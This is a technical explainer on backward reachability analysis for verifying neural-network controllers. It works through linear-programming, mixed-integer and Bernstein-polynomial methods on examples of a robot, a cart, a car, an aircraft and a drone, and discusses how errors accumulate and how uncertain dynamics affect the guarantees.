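1. For each state variable, find the largest and smallest values from which some allowed action leads to the target. Each of these is a *linear program*, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The constraints are that Ax + Bu + c lies in the target and that u respects the action limits. The results form a box R around the open-loop set.
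2. Bound the network over R by two affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), so that Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in R. The tool for this, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer.
3. Solve the linear programs again, with x restricted to R and u restricted to the range between the two functions. The results form a smaller box P, which contains the closed-loop set.

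The box P then becomes the target for the next step back.

A robot moves on a line according to x′ = x + u, where the action u is between −1 and 1, and an obstacle occupies the interval from −1 to 1. For x up to 2, the robot's policy is the one-unit network π(x) = ReLU(x) − 1, which moves it left when x is below 1 and right when x is above 1. The exact set of states that lead to the obstacle in one step is the interval from 0 to 1.

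Part 1 gives R = [−2, 2], since the robot can move at most one unit. On this interval, ReLU(x) lies above the line x and below the line x/2 + 1, so part 2 gives

x − 1 ≤ π(x) ≤ x/2

In part 3, the most rightward action must end at or to the right of −1. This requires x + x/2 ≥ −1, so the smallest possible x is −2/3. The most leftward action must end at or to the left of 1. This requires x + x − 1 ≤ 1, so the largest possible x is 1. The box is P = [−2/3, 1].

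This set is larger than the exact one but still lies inside the obstacle, so a robot outside the obstacle cannot enter it in one step. The same holds at every later step, so the robot never enters it. Rober and colleagues prove this stopping rule in general, which means a one-step calculation can rule out collisions over any horizon.

### Why the earlier inner sets could not certify avoidance

Everett and colleagues had used the first two parts in 2021, but their third part kept only the states from which *every* action between the two functions leads to the target. On the line, the most leftward action must lead to −1 or above, so x ≥ 0, and the most rightward must lead to 1 or below, so x ≤ 2/3. The set is therefore [0, 2/3].

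Every state in this set leads to the target, but the set leaves out others that do too. A robot at 0.9 moves to 0.8 and is still in the obstacle, yet 0.9 lies outside the set. Looser bounds on the network also make the set smaller. Everett and colleagues tested a two-variable system and found clear gaps in this kind of set, because the calculation returned nothing for some parts of the target. An analyst who treated such a set as a complete list of failures would approve more starting states as the bounds got looser.

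### Counting the linear programs

The affine bounds are loose if the network bends a lot within R. BReach-LP can therefore split R into pieces, bound the network on each one and combine the results. The number of linear programs is

2 · n · N_r · τ

where n is the number of state variables, N_r the number of pieces and τ the number of steps. The 2 is there because each variable needs a maximum and a minimum. For the robot in the plane, with 16 pieces and nine steps, this gives 2 · 2 · 16 · 9 = 576. The formula leaves out the programs for R itself, which add 2 · n per step, or 36 here.

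The number of linear programs usually grows faster than linearly with the number of variables, because N_r does. Rober and colleagues tested a quadrotor with six variables (three positions and three velocities) that has to avoid a box-shaped obstacle. With a uniform grid, they needed five divisions per variable to prove it safe, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 pieces and more than a million linear programs for six steps. The calculation took 3,796 seconds.

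Solving the programs in a more efficient form and skipping those that could not enlarge the box reduced the time to 1,365 seconds. Choosing the pieces better reduced it further, to 28 seconds. The paper's *guided partitioning* method first simulates random states to see roughly where the true set lies, then repeatedly splits the piece furthest from it, so 750 pieces were enough.

### How errors build up

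Because each box becomes the next target, its extra states carry over into the next step back, as they did for the cart. The robot on the line shows how this affects longer horizons:

| Steps back | Exact set | BReach-LP | With multi-step constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.67 to 1 | −0.67 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.37 to 1 | −0.10 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 to 1 | −0.12 to 1 | 0.39 to 1 |

The BReach-LP interval is 1.7 times as long as the exact one after one step and 4.5 times as long after three. All of this error comes from the bounds on the network. With two or more variables, using boxes adds further error, because the true sets are often slanted and a box around a slanted set has corners that lie outside the set. The build-up of this additional error is known as the *wrapping effect*.

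The last column of the table shows the first remedy, in which each linear program constrains the whole trajectory, not just the step into the previous box. The trajectory must pass through every later box, obey the bounds on the network at each step and end in the original target. This excludes many states that can reach the previous box but could not continue to the obstacle.

Two algorithms use these constraints. ReBReach-LP runs BReach-LP first and refines its boxes afterwards, while HyBReach-LP applies the constraints from the start. Rober and colleagues compared all three on a *double integrator*, a point on a line whose action is its acceleration:

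position′ = position + velocity + u/2

velocity′ = velocity + u

The policy has two layers of five units. The error is the extra area of the final box, divided by the area of the tightest box around the true set. An error of 24.5 therefore means that the final box has 25.5 times the area of the tightest box.

| Method | Time | Error after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 0.86 s | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 0.84 s | 4.68 |
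| ReBReach-LP | 1.43 s | 2.97 |

HyBReach-LP is the obvious choice over BReach-LP because it takes no longer and removes four fifths of the error. It proved the planar robot safe in 2.0 seconds.

### Splitting the target as well

Finer pieces reduce the error only up to a point. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) trace this limit to the later part of the trajectory. Splitting the region for the second step back gives tight bounds there, but the trajectory still has to cross the first box, where a single pair of affine functions bounds the network's behaviour over the entire box, and more splitting at the second step cannot tighten that pair. Using rotated rectangles instead of boxes, which fits slanted sets better, did not remove the limit either.

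Their algorithm, HyBReach-LP+, also splits the target. Each piece of the target has its own sequence of smaller boxes, so the bounds on the network stay tighter at every step. The algorithm now solves 2 · n · S · Q · τ linear programs, with S pieces of the region and Q pieces of the target.

On the double integrator, splitting the region into 144 pieces without splitting the target left an error that splitting the region further could not reduce. When the target was split into 16 parts and the region for each part into nine pieces, also 144 in total, the error approached zero. Splitting only the target did worst because the open-loop regions stayed large. Averaged over five targets at the same computation time, splitting both reduced the error by almost a factor of ten.

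### Shrinking the region again and again

ReBReach-LP is more accurate than HyBReach-LP because its second pass bounds the network over the boxes from the first pass, which are smaller than the open-loop sets. *DRIP* repeats this refinement as many times as the analyst wants. It bounds the closed loop over R to obtain a smaller set, then does the same over each new set.

On the line, the first round gave [−2/3, 1]. Over this interval, the upper line for the ReLU is 0.6x + 0.4, so the robot can reach −1 only if x + 0.6x − 0.6 ≥ −1, which means x ≥ −1/4. The next rounds give lower bounds of −1/9 and −1/19, approaching the exact value of 0. Every round is valid because each set still contains all the failing states.

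DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes. CROWN can bound any linear combination of the next state's variables, so DRIP uses it to bound the combinations that define the target's faces. Each bound directly gives a face of the backward set. This avoids the boxes' empty corners and most of the linear programs. Without any splitting, DRIP's final error on the five-step double integrator was 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's, at a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds. The comparison does not include HyBReach-LP or HyBReach-LP+, which had already removed much of BReach-LP's error.

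For the robot in the plane, DRIP split the obstacle into four parts and shrank each region 15 times. The resulting one-step set lay entirely inside the obstacle, so by the stopping rule the robot is safe from every start outside the obstacle for any number of steps. The earlier proof covered one starting square and nine steps.

The polytopes may become complicated because every round can add a face for each face of the target, and the finished polytope is the target for the next step. With two state variables and five rounds per step, the worst case is 24 faces after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. This problem did not arise in the experiments. If it did, an analyst could enclose the polytope in a simpler one but would lose some accuracy.

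### Using the target inside the network

CROWN's bounds depend on the range of values each unit might receive. If a unit's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, its ReLU is a straight line over that range and adds no error. The methods described so far derive these ranges from the region of states alone. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that also uses the fact that the trajectory has to end in the target, which rules out many values inside the network.

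Write the target as the outputs y with Hy + d ≤ 0, and let q(x) be the quantity to bound, such as a state variable or the input to some unit. INVPROP minimises

q(x) + γ · (H f(x) + d), with γ ≥ 0

over the whole region. For any x that reaches the target, the bracket is zero or negative, so this sum is no larger than q(x). Its minimum is therefore a valid lower bound for every choice of γ, and INVPROP adjusts γ to raise the bound as far as it can.

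On the line, let q(x) = x and use the condition that the next position is at least −1. With γ = 0, the bound is −2, the edge of the region. The earlier bounds give f(x) ≤ 1.5x, so with γ = 2/3 the sum is at least x − (2/3)(1.5x + 1) = −2/3. This matches the linear program's answer without using a solver. Tighter ranges for one layer then help tighten the others, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly.

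To cover several steps, Kotha and colleagues build the matrices A and B into the network and chain copies of it. Ten steps of the double integrator become a network of 21 layers. They describe each backward set with 40 straight edges and divide its area by that of the true set:

| Method | Area ratio after ten steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, with splitting | 4,021 | 42.9 s |
| INVPROP, without splitting | 1.46 | 17.9 s |

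These ratios are not directly comparable with the five-step errors above, because the horizon is twice as long and the denominator is the true set rather than the tightest box around it. Even that tightest box would have a ratio above 1, so part of INVPROP's advantage comes from its 40-sided shape. Kotha and colleagues left DRIP out of the test because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps.

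On the quadrotor, both methods produced boxes, which makes for a fairer comparison of the bounds themselves. The volumes cover the three position variables for one step back:

| Method | Pieces | Volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | 1 | 64 | 11.8 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 662 s |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 214 s |

The last two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570, although the paper gives 257. The obstacle has a volume of 8, so INVPROP's box is far smaller than a proof of safety requires. INVPROP is also not clearly the fastest way to prove safety. Guided partitioning had already certified this quadrotor in 28 seconds, though on a different computer, and Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with uniform partitioning instead.

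INVPROP's refinement takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth. Each step adds layers, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the refinement time. For very large networks, one can apply the target condition only to the last few layers. Kotha and colleagues did this on an object-detection network with 167,000 units and proved 54 of 116 difficult robustness properties, compared with 48 without the target condition.

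### If A or B is slightly wrong

Every linear program requires Ax + Bu + c to land in the target. This condition defines the open-loop box, appears again when the program adds the bounds on the network, and is repeated for each step of the trajectory when there are multi-step constraints. DRIP and INVPROP use the same matrices when they bound the closed loop. The proofs in all these papers assume that the matrices are known exactly.

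For the robot on the line, A and B are both 1, and the certificate covers every start outside the obstacle. If the true value of A is 0.99, the next position to the right of 0 is 1.99x − 1 instead of 2x − 1. A robot at 1.005 then moves into the obstacle, to 0.99995. A robot that starts anywhere between 1 and about 1.01 eventually collides, although the certificate covers those starts. An error in B would not cause a collision here as long as B stays positive, because the policy's action is close to zero at the obstacle's right edge and points away from the obstacle everywhere else outside it. A policy that relies on a well-timed swerve would be more sensitive to errors in B.

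In general, errors δA and δB shift the next state by δA·x + δB·u, and the closed loop can then magnify that shift. On the line, the shift doubles with each further step while the robot is between 0 and 2.

If the engineer can bound the shift, they can recover the guarantee by enlarging the target by the largest possible shift before each step back, which makes the result a may-set. With a shift of up to 0.02 on the line, the right-hand end of the failing set moves from 1 to 1.01, then to 1.015, and never passes 1.02. A robot that starts at 1.03 is safe for any horizon, but one that starts at 1.01 is no longer certified safe. Everett and colleagues leave uncertainty in A and B to future work.

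The model of the robot in the plane, x′ = x + u, also treats it as a point that can move in any direction. A wheeled robot cannot move sideways. The model is accurate only if a lower-level controller carries out each velocity command as intended. The linear programs rely on this model, so a fault in that controller could cause a collision from a state outside all the backward sets.

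## A cart, a car and a rotating aircraft: nonlinear dynamics and short backward horizons

The robot in the plane moved according to x′ = x + u, so linear programs were enough for each step back. A car driving at speed v with heading θ moves forward at a rate of v cos θ, and no matrices A and B reproduce that product exactly. Enclosing each curved term between flat surfaces still gives valid bounds, but the sets become larger and each step back takes much longer to compute. Akinwande and colleagues did this for three small systems and went back at most five steps.

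### Three systems with almost no uncertainty

The systems come from the ARCH competition, where developers compare their verification tools on shared problems. Akinwande and colleagues trained networks of three sizes for each system.

| | Cart (TORA) | Unicycle car | Rotating aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4: the cart's position and speed, a swinging weight's angle and rotation rate | 4: two for position, heading, speed | 6: three for orientation, three for rotation rates |
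| Time step | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Full horizon | 20 steps | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| ReLU units in the policy | 150, 300 or 600 | 250, 500 or 1,000 | 96, 192 or 384 |

In each system, the next state is

x′ = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)δ

where F is the known part of the motion, u the network's output, ε the disturbance and δ the time step. The cart hangs on a spring, and F(x) = (x₂, −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, x₄, 0). Its only curved term is the sine, so it is the easiest of the three. The aircraft's equations multiply up to three variables together.

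The disturbance is zero for the aircraft and changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.0001. The may-sets and must-sets are therefore nearly the same, and most of the looseness in the results below comes from the approximations.

The formula itself simplifies the motion by holding all rates of change constant during each step. A frictionless spring swings with constant amplitude, but under this formula its swings grow by 0.5% per step, or about 10% over the cart's 20 steps. As with ACAS Xu, the analysis can also miss a collision between checks. At its starting speed of 1.5, the car covers 0.3 units per step and could clip a corner of its obstacle, a square 0.4 units wide.

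### Enclosing a curve between straight lines

Take a puck that slows down through air resistance, with speeds between 0 and 5:

v′ = v − 0.1v²

Which speeds lead to a speed between 2 and 2.1 one step later? The exact answer is 2.764 to 3, but a linear solver cannot handle v². Over the whole range, v² lies below the line 5v and above the line 5v − 6.25, so

0.5v ≤ v′ ≤ 0.5v + 0.625

The puck can reach 2 or more only if 0.5v + 0.625 ≥ 2, which means v ≥ 2.75. It can reach 2.1 or less only if 0.5v ≤ 2.1, which means v ≤ 4.2. The resulting interval contains the exact one but is six times as long.

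Speeds outside this interval are now irrelevant, so the analyst can draw new lines that have to enclose the curve only between 2.75 and 4.2. The gap between the lines shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so the answer improves quickly:

| Round | Speeds considered | Gap between the lines for v² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 | 6.25 | 2.75 to 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.75 to 4.2 | 0.53 | 2.75 to 3.10 |
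| 3 | 2.75 to 3.10 | 0.03 | 2.758 to 3.006 |
| 4 | 2.758 to 3.006 | 0.015 | 2.761 to 3.000 |

Akinwande and colleagues call their version of this procedure DRiPy. It extends DRIP, which does the same for linear dynamics. They run up to ten rounds and stop earlier if a round shrinks the set's volume by less than about 1%.

A function of two variables, such as v cos θ, is bounded by surfaces instead of lines. The analyst picks a set of points, calculates a safe lower and upper value at each one, and joins neighbouring points into triangles. Over each triangle, the function lies between two flat surfaces. More points give a tighter enclosure but more triangles for the solver to process.

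The triangles and the network then go into one *mixed-integer linear program*, in which binary variables select the triangle and record whether each ReLU is on. For a unit with input z between l and h and output t, the constraints are

t ≥ 0, t ≥ z, t ≤ hb, t ≤ z − l(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1

The constraints force t to be zero if b = 0 and to equal z if b = 1. The program requires the next state to lie in the target and minimises or maximises one state variable. The solver may choose any allowed disturbance, so the optimal values bound the may-set. Each round solves two programs per variable, eight for the car and twelve for the aircraft, and the resulting bounds form a box.

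Rober and colleagues had already developed HyBReach-MILP, a method of this kind for nonlinear systems. It describes the curved terms more precisely, which makes the programs harder to solve. Unlike DRiPy, it also needs limits on the network's output in advance to narrow down the states it considers, and it works poorly if those limits are loose.

### One step at a time or several at once

In what Akinwande and colleagues call *concrete* analysis, each box becomes the target for the next step back, as in BReach-LP. This takes the least computation per step, but a box doesn't capture how variables are related. For example, suppose cars west of an obstacle hit it when driving east, and cars east of it hit it when driving west. The smallest box around both groups also contains cars driving away from the obstacle.

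*Symbolic* analysis puts all the steps into one program, like the multi-step constraints for the planar robot, so each extra step adds another copy of the network and the enclosures. With the largest car policy, five steps can require 5,000 binary variables for the network alone, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. A hybrid version first computes the boxes one step at a time, then uses them to narrow the joint program.

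### Five steps back from an obstacle

For the main comparison, Akinwande and colleagues analysed five steps jointly, which covers one second for the car and half a second for the other two systems. They limited each solver call to 900 seconds. If the time ran out, they used the best bound the solver had proved, so the box was still valid but could be very loose. The table gives the time and the volume of the outer set for the smallest policies.

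| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 1.1 s; 0.144 | 1.6 s; 0.167 | 5.2 s; 0.042 |
| Car | 5,501 s; 1,840 | 60.6 s; 151 | 1,898 s; 40 |
| Aircraft | 1,872 s; 373,000 | 77.8 s; 25,700 | 1,166 s; 125 |

On the cart, HyBReach-MILP was the fastest, and its greater precision made its set smaller than unrefined DRiPy's. On the other two systems it often ran out of time, so its large volumes are partly due to the time limit.

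The aircraft's whole operating range has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's box fills 63% of it and would be useless for most safety proofs. Refined DRiPy's box fills 0.02%, which is still much larger than the obstacle's volume of 0.0004. On average, the box is about eight times as wide as the obstacle in each direction. There is no exact set to compare it with, so we don't know how much of the extra space is error.

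Refinement made the analysis of the small car policy 31 times slower. The medium policy needed fewer rounds of refinement and took only 125 seconds in total, so running time is hard to predict from network size.

The paper also gives the range of speeds to be analysed for the car as −1 to 1, although the car starts at 1.5. This may be a misprint, since the obstacle is defined for speeds from −2 to 2. If it isn't, the backward sets leave out every state at the car's starting speed, and a proof based on them would not cover those states.

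### Boxes that are certain to reach a goal

The cart, the car and the aircraft also have goals to reach. Proving that they will reach them requires an inner approximation of the must-set, because an outer approximation may contain states from which the system misses the goal.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a short early version of the work, defined only the must-set and used it for obstacles too. With disturbances, this could make a dangerous state look safe, and the full paper uses the may-set for obstacles instead.

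To find an inner set, Akinwande and colleagues guess a box inside the outer set and test it by going forward. They compute an outer approximation of all the states that the box could lead to. If this lies entirely within the goal, every state in the box reaches the goal, whatever the disturbance. They have three ways of guessing:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the forward check succeeds. This takes many checks, and the result is small if the true set is off-centre.
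- CRISP tests sample points from the outer box and finds the largest box within the convex hull of the successful ones. This fails if the true set is ring-shaped, because the hull fills the hole.
- CLEAN finds the largest box that contains none of the failed samples. It can avoid holes, but it needs binary variables for every failed sample.

If a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, it becomes the new region to sample from, and the search repeats up to ten times.

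### Balls around successful samples

To build inner sets, *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) instead simulates states spread evenly over a chosen region and keeps those that reach the goal after k steps. For each of these, a mixed-integer program finds the nearest state that misses the goal. All states closer than that must also reach the goal, so they form a ball inside the true set. (Under the distance measure used here, this ball is a box with equal sides.) The idea comes from image classification, where a similar calculation finds how much an image can change before the network might label it differently.

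The method also works with enclosures of nonlinear dynamics. An enclosure includes extra next states, some of which may miss the goal even when the true next state reaches it. The nearest miss found using the enclosure is therefore no farther away than the nearest true miss, so the ball may be smaller but is still valid.

The preprint, *BURNS* (2025), tests this on a robot that moves at constant speed while a network chooses its heading:

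| Balls per step | Total time for seven steps | Share of the true set covered, all steps together | Share covered at step seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 minutes | 59% | 34% |
| 15 | 8.5 minutes | 88% | 64% |
| 25 | 13.2 minutes | 94% | 80% |

With 15 or more balls per step, the combined set completely covered one of two candidate starting squares, which proved that every start in that square reaches the goal within seven steps. The set never fully covered the other square, but this does not prove that any start in it fails. The seventh step took more than half of the computing time, so a much longer horizon would not be practical without changing the method.

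Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented BURNS and compared it with their own methods over five steps. These are the results for the smallest policies:

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 33 s; 0.00064 | 6.6 s; 0.00002 | 8.5 s; 0.00038 | 6.8 s; 0.000002 |
| Car | 606 s; none | 158 s; 0.0059 | 137 s; 0.019 | 50 s; 0.017 |
| Aircraft | 558 s; none | 18,041 s; 0.00013 | 5,297 s; 0.00069 | 13,828 s; 0.00041 |

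On the cart, BURNS found the largest set but took about four times as long as CRISP. On the car, BURNS returned only balls of zero radius. It ran for 606 seconds, so a call to the solver probably reached its 600-second limit without proving that any positive radius was safe.

On the aircraft, BURNS had trouble finding any successful samples. CRISP's box fills about one part in 860 million of the operating range, and Akinwande and colleagues ran out of memory beyond 50 million samples. CRISP and CLEAN avoid this problem by sampling only from the outer set. Sidrane and Tumova choose their sampling region from simulated trajectories, so a smaller region might also have helped BURNS.

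CRISP's box for the aircraft is, on average, about 0.3 times as wide as the goal. Its volume is a much smaller fraction of the goal's volume of 1, because volume multiplies the widths in all six dimensions. CRISP took almost an hour and a half to find this box, which covers half a second of motion.

### Joining forward and backward sets

Five steps of backward analysis don't cover the car's 50-step drive, so Akinwande and colleagues combine forward and backward analysis in a strategy called FaBRIC. It follows the system forward from its start for F steps and backward from the end for B steps, with F + B equal to the full horizon.

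For a goal, the forward set after F steps must lie entirely within the goal's inner backward set. For an obstacle, no forward set up to step F may touch the obstacle, which rules out a collision during those steps. The forward set at step F must also avoid all the obstacle's outer backward sets for up to B steps, which rules out a collision during the next B steps.

| System, largest policy | Steps analysed backward | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, obstacle |
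|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 5 of 20 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Car | 3 of 50 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft | 2 of 10 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward analysis checks both the goal and the obstacle, so its time should be compared with the sum of the two FaBRIC times. By this measure, FaBRIC is 3.7 times as fast for the largest car policy but takes twice as long for the aircraft. Computing the shared forward part only once should reduce FaBRIC's total time. For the cart, forward analysis is so quick that adding backward sets only makes the process slower.

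Akinwande and colleagues used forward analysis for at least three quarters of every horizon. For the car, the backward part covers only the last 0.6 of 10 seconds. They expect a backward step to take more computation than a forward step, because the backward program contains the forward one and inner sets also need repeated forward checks. They leave the best split between forward and backward analysis to future work.

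Surprisingly, replacing three of the 50 steps made the car's analysis several times faster. The published times are totals, so they do not show how much of the speedup came from the backward sets. Some of it may have come from shortening the last block of forward steps, since solving time rises steeply with the number of steps in a block.

### Changing the network instead

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, make backward analysis easier by replacing the ReLU units with polynomials. They write each polynomial in *Bernstein form*, which for degree two on the interval from 0 to 1 is

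q(z) = c₀(1 − z)² + 2c₁z(1 − z) + c₂z²

The polynomial lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. For example, z² has the coefficients 0, 0 and 1. If the input lies between ½ and 1, a short calculation changes the coefficients to ¼, ½ and 1, so the output lies between ¼ and 1. Because these coefficients increase, the curve never falls on that interval, and limits on the output then give limits on the input.

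BernBRS repeats three operations:

1. It encloses each unit between two parallel lines and combines these into linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output.
2. It works back from the target through the layers, removing values that could not lead there.
3. If some inputs remain undecided, it splits the region and starts again on the parts.

BernBRS turns the linear bounds into inner and outer sets much as PREMAP does, but it produces both in one run. Because the lines are parallel, the gap between the final bounds is exactly the sum of the units' contributions. BernBRS uses this to choose the split that should reduce the gap most. It can split one input, split the range of one unit, or restrict many units at once to the narrow bands where nearly all their values fall. Restricting p units this way creates at most 2p + 1 parts instead of 3ᵖ.

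Albool and Shoukry first checked BernBRS on random networks with two inputs, then tested it on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. For networks with two layers of 100 units, the inner sets covered between 43% and 85% of the true set on average. For networks with four layers of 500 units and a somewhat larger range of inputs, they covered between 2% and 48%. A CROWN-based method with similar running time found no inner set in any of 108 runs, and its outer set excluded nothing in 105 of them. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with PREMAP or INVPROP, which require ReLU networks, so the tests do not show that changing the architecture works better than the best methods for ReLU.

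They also applied it to a language model. They trained a Bernstein network to imitate the last block of TinyBERT, a small model used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and allowed one word to vary in each of 43 sentences. BernBRS proved that the imitation's classification stays the same for 6,320 of 6,321 candidate words, and TinyBERT's classification stayed the same for all of them. This test involves a single pass through a network, with no trajectory.

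The test closest to the car and the aircraft used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. Its policy had one layer of 128 Bernstein units, and the robot fell in 8 of 50 runs. For five of these falls, Albool and Shoukry worked backward from a forward tilt of at least one radian to find nearby states that also lead to a fall. They merged the policy and the dynamics into a network with 40 layers, which let them trace back as many as 20 steps, or one second. The 200 analyses took 12.4 hours of GPU time in total.

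This is four times as many steps as Akinwande and colleagues managed, with almost three times as many variables as the aircraft, but the dynamics are much simpler. Albool and Shoukry replaced the simulator with a linear approximation around each recorded fall and did not bound the error. They state that the certificates apply only to the linear model. They describe replaying certified states in the full simulator but do not report how many led to a fall. Some states in the merged network had values around a million, far beyond what a running robot could reach.

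### Training a controller from backward sets

An analyst can linearise the dynamics and keep the guarantee by bounding the error. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* for a car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. They plan a route to the goal, linearise the dynamics around it, and use second derivatives to bound the linear model's error. They then treat that error as an extra disturbance.

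They compute a series of inner sets along the route, working backward from the goal. From every state in one set, some allowed control leads into the next set despite any disturbance, and none of the sets touches an obstacle. The calculation requires the linearised dynamics to be invertible, so it would not work for a rule that maps several states to one, such as the braking rule for the cart on the track.

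The sets show that a suitable control exists, but a network must still be trained to produce it. For each time step, Xu and colleagues train a small network on 100 states from the current set, 60 of them near its edge. Training penalises the network for missing the next set and rewards it for landing near the centre. It took seven to nine minutes for each of three starting points.

*Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) also computes inner backward sets for nonlinear systems, but uses them to optimise a sequence of controls that reaches the goal.

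Xu and colleagues tested the finished networks in simulation rather than verifying them with reachability tools, which they consider impractical over so many steps. They simulated 1,000 runs for each starting point, with random disturbances up to three times as large as those in their model, and every run reached the goal safely. For one starting point, they also enlarged the set of starting states by 10%, 20% and 30%, and every run still reached the goal safely.

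If 1,000 independent runs all succeed, the chance that the next one does too is at least 1,000 in 1,001, averaged over the random choice of all the runs. This is the basis for the 99.9% guarantee. The guarantee assumes that new disturbances follow the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it does not cover a steady wind that pushes the car towards an obstacle.

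## When the dynamics are learned or random

Most of the calculations so far relied on a known rule f that gives one next state for each action. Engineers often don't have such a rule. They may have to learn the dynamics from recorded motion, and the system may respond a little differently to the same action each time. The backward calculation still works, but its result depends on how well the engineer has estimated the model's errors, or on how much risk they accept.

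### A cart with the wrong brakes

Suppose the analyst believes that the cart's brakes remove two units of speed per step, while the real brakes remove one. In the analyst's model, a braking cart always stops at once, because its speed never exceeds 2. The policy brakes at positions 4 and 5, and a cart at position 3 can get no further than position 5, so no cart in the model hits the wall. The set P₁ is therefore empty, and the recursion certifies all 18 states after one step, even though seven of them lead to a crash with the real brakes.

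The model and the real cart differ only when the cart brakes at speed 2, because from speeds 0 and 1 both kinds of brake leave it stationary. This affects 6 of the 54 state-action pairs, so an engineer could test the model on all the other 48 and find no error.

Now suppose the analyst knows how the brakes behave, but each braking command may fail and leave the speed unchanged. From (5,1), the cart may then either stop at (5,0) or crash. The may-set grows to 16 states, leaving out only (4,0) and (5,0), where the cart is already standing still. The policy accelerates from every position below 4, so the cart will eventually need its brakes. The must-set still has seven states, because the cart crashes from those states even when the brakes work.

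The may-set treats a likely crash and a far-fetched one alike. If each command fails independently with probability 0.1, the analyst can compute the probability φ of a crash instead:

φ(s) = 1 if s is a crash; otherwise φ(s) = the average of φ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities

From (5,1), the cart crashes if the brakes fail, so φ = 0.1. From (4,2), it crashes at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to (5,1), so φ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. From (4,1), it crashes only if the brakes fail twice, so φ = 0.01.

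| Probability of a crash | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0), (1,1), (1,2), (2,0), (3,1), (3,2), (5,2) |
| 0.19 | (0,1), (0,2), (1,0), (2,1), (2,2), (4,2) |
| 0.1 | (5,1) |
| 0.01 | (3,0), (4,1) |
| 0 | (4,0), (5,0) |

The unsafe set has 16 states if the engineer accepts no risk, 14 if they accept a risk of up to 5%, and seven if they accept up to 20%. Someone therefore has to choose a risk limit when the dynamics involve chance. With deterministic dynamics, φ is always 0 or 1, so every limit between those values gives the same set.

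The probabilities also depend on how the failures are correlated. Suppose the brakes are broken throughout one run in ten and always work in the others. A single command still fails 10% of the time, but a cart at (4,1) now crashes with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01. The 5% limit then marks 16 states.

### A learned model with a box of errors

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent records how its actions change the state, fits a model to these records and uses the model to train a policy. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, verified policies of this kind for a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone. Both the model and the policy were neural networks. Their method has four steps:

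1. Train the model f̂ on some of the recorded transitions.
2. Measure its prediction errors on the remaining transitions, the validation data. Calculate their standard deviation σ for each state variable, and allow for errors of up to 3σ in either direction.
3. Work forward from the starting states. If the resulting tube misses every obstacle, declare the policy safe.
4. Otherwise, work backward from the obstacles. The starting states inside the backward tube are unsafe, and the policy may still be used from the others.

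The model's error d is treated as a bounded disturbance, much like the pursuer in the aircraft game:

ds/dt = f̂(s, π(s)) + d, with each dᵢ between −3σᵢ and 3σᵢ

In the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, this changes only the term H. If p₁ to pₙ are the components of ∇V, the worst error for an obstacle gives

H = ∇V · f̂(s, π(s)) − 3σ₁|p₁| − … − 3σₙ|pₙ|

Each error is most harmful at one end of its range, so the solver does not have to search for the worst combination. Gupta and Hwang write the formula with plus signs, which is correct when the target is a goal, and explain that the error has to lower H when the target is unsafe. Keeping the plus signs for an obstacle would give a must-set, which contains only the starts that reach the obstacle under every possible error, so some dangerous starts would look safe.

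The ground robot had two state variables, its coordinates, and the policy chose its speed and direction. It started within 0.7 units of the origin and had to reach a goal 7.5 units away without touching two rectangular obstacles. Gupta and Hwang trained three models on different amounts of data:

| Transitions used | σ for the first coordinate | σ for the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.00114 | 0.00120 |
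| 600 | 0.00045 | 0.00053 |
| 1,000 | 0.00031 | 0.00042 |

They trained three policies with each model, for 100, 300 and 600 episodes. The forward tubes of all nine policies touched the second obstacle, although training had penalised collisions. Because the robot was simulated, they could repeat the forward analysis with the true dynamics, and they got the same result for each policy.

The backward tubes showed which starting states to avoid. One policy had no safe starting state, even though its model was the most accurate of the three. Neither more data nor longer training consistently increased the share of the starting circle that was safe. Gupta and Hwang checked the tubes against simulated trajectories and found that they were most accurate for the model with the least data. They call the remaining errors small but do not report how many unsafe starting states the method labelled safe.

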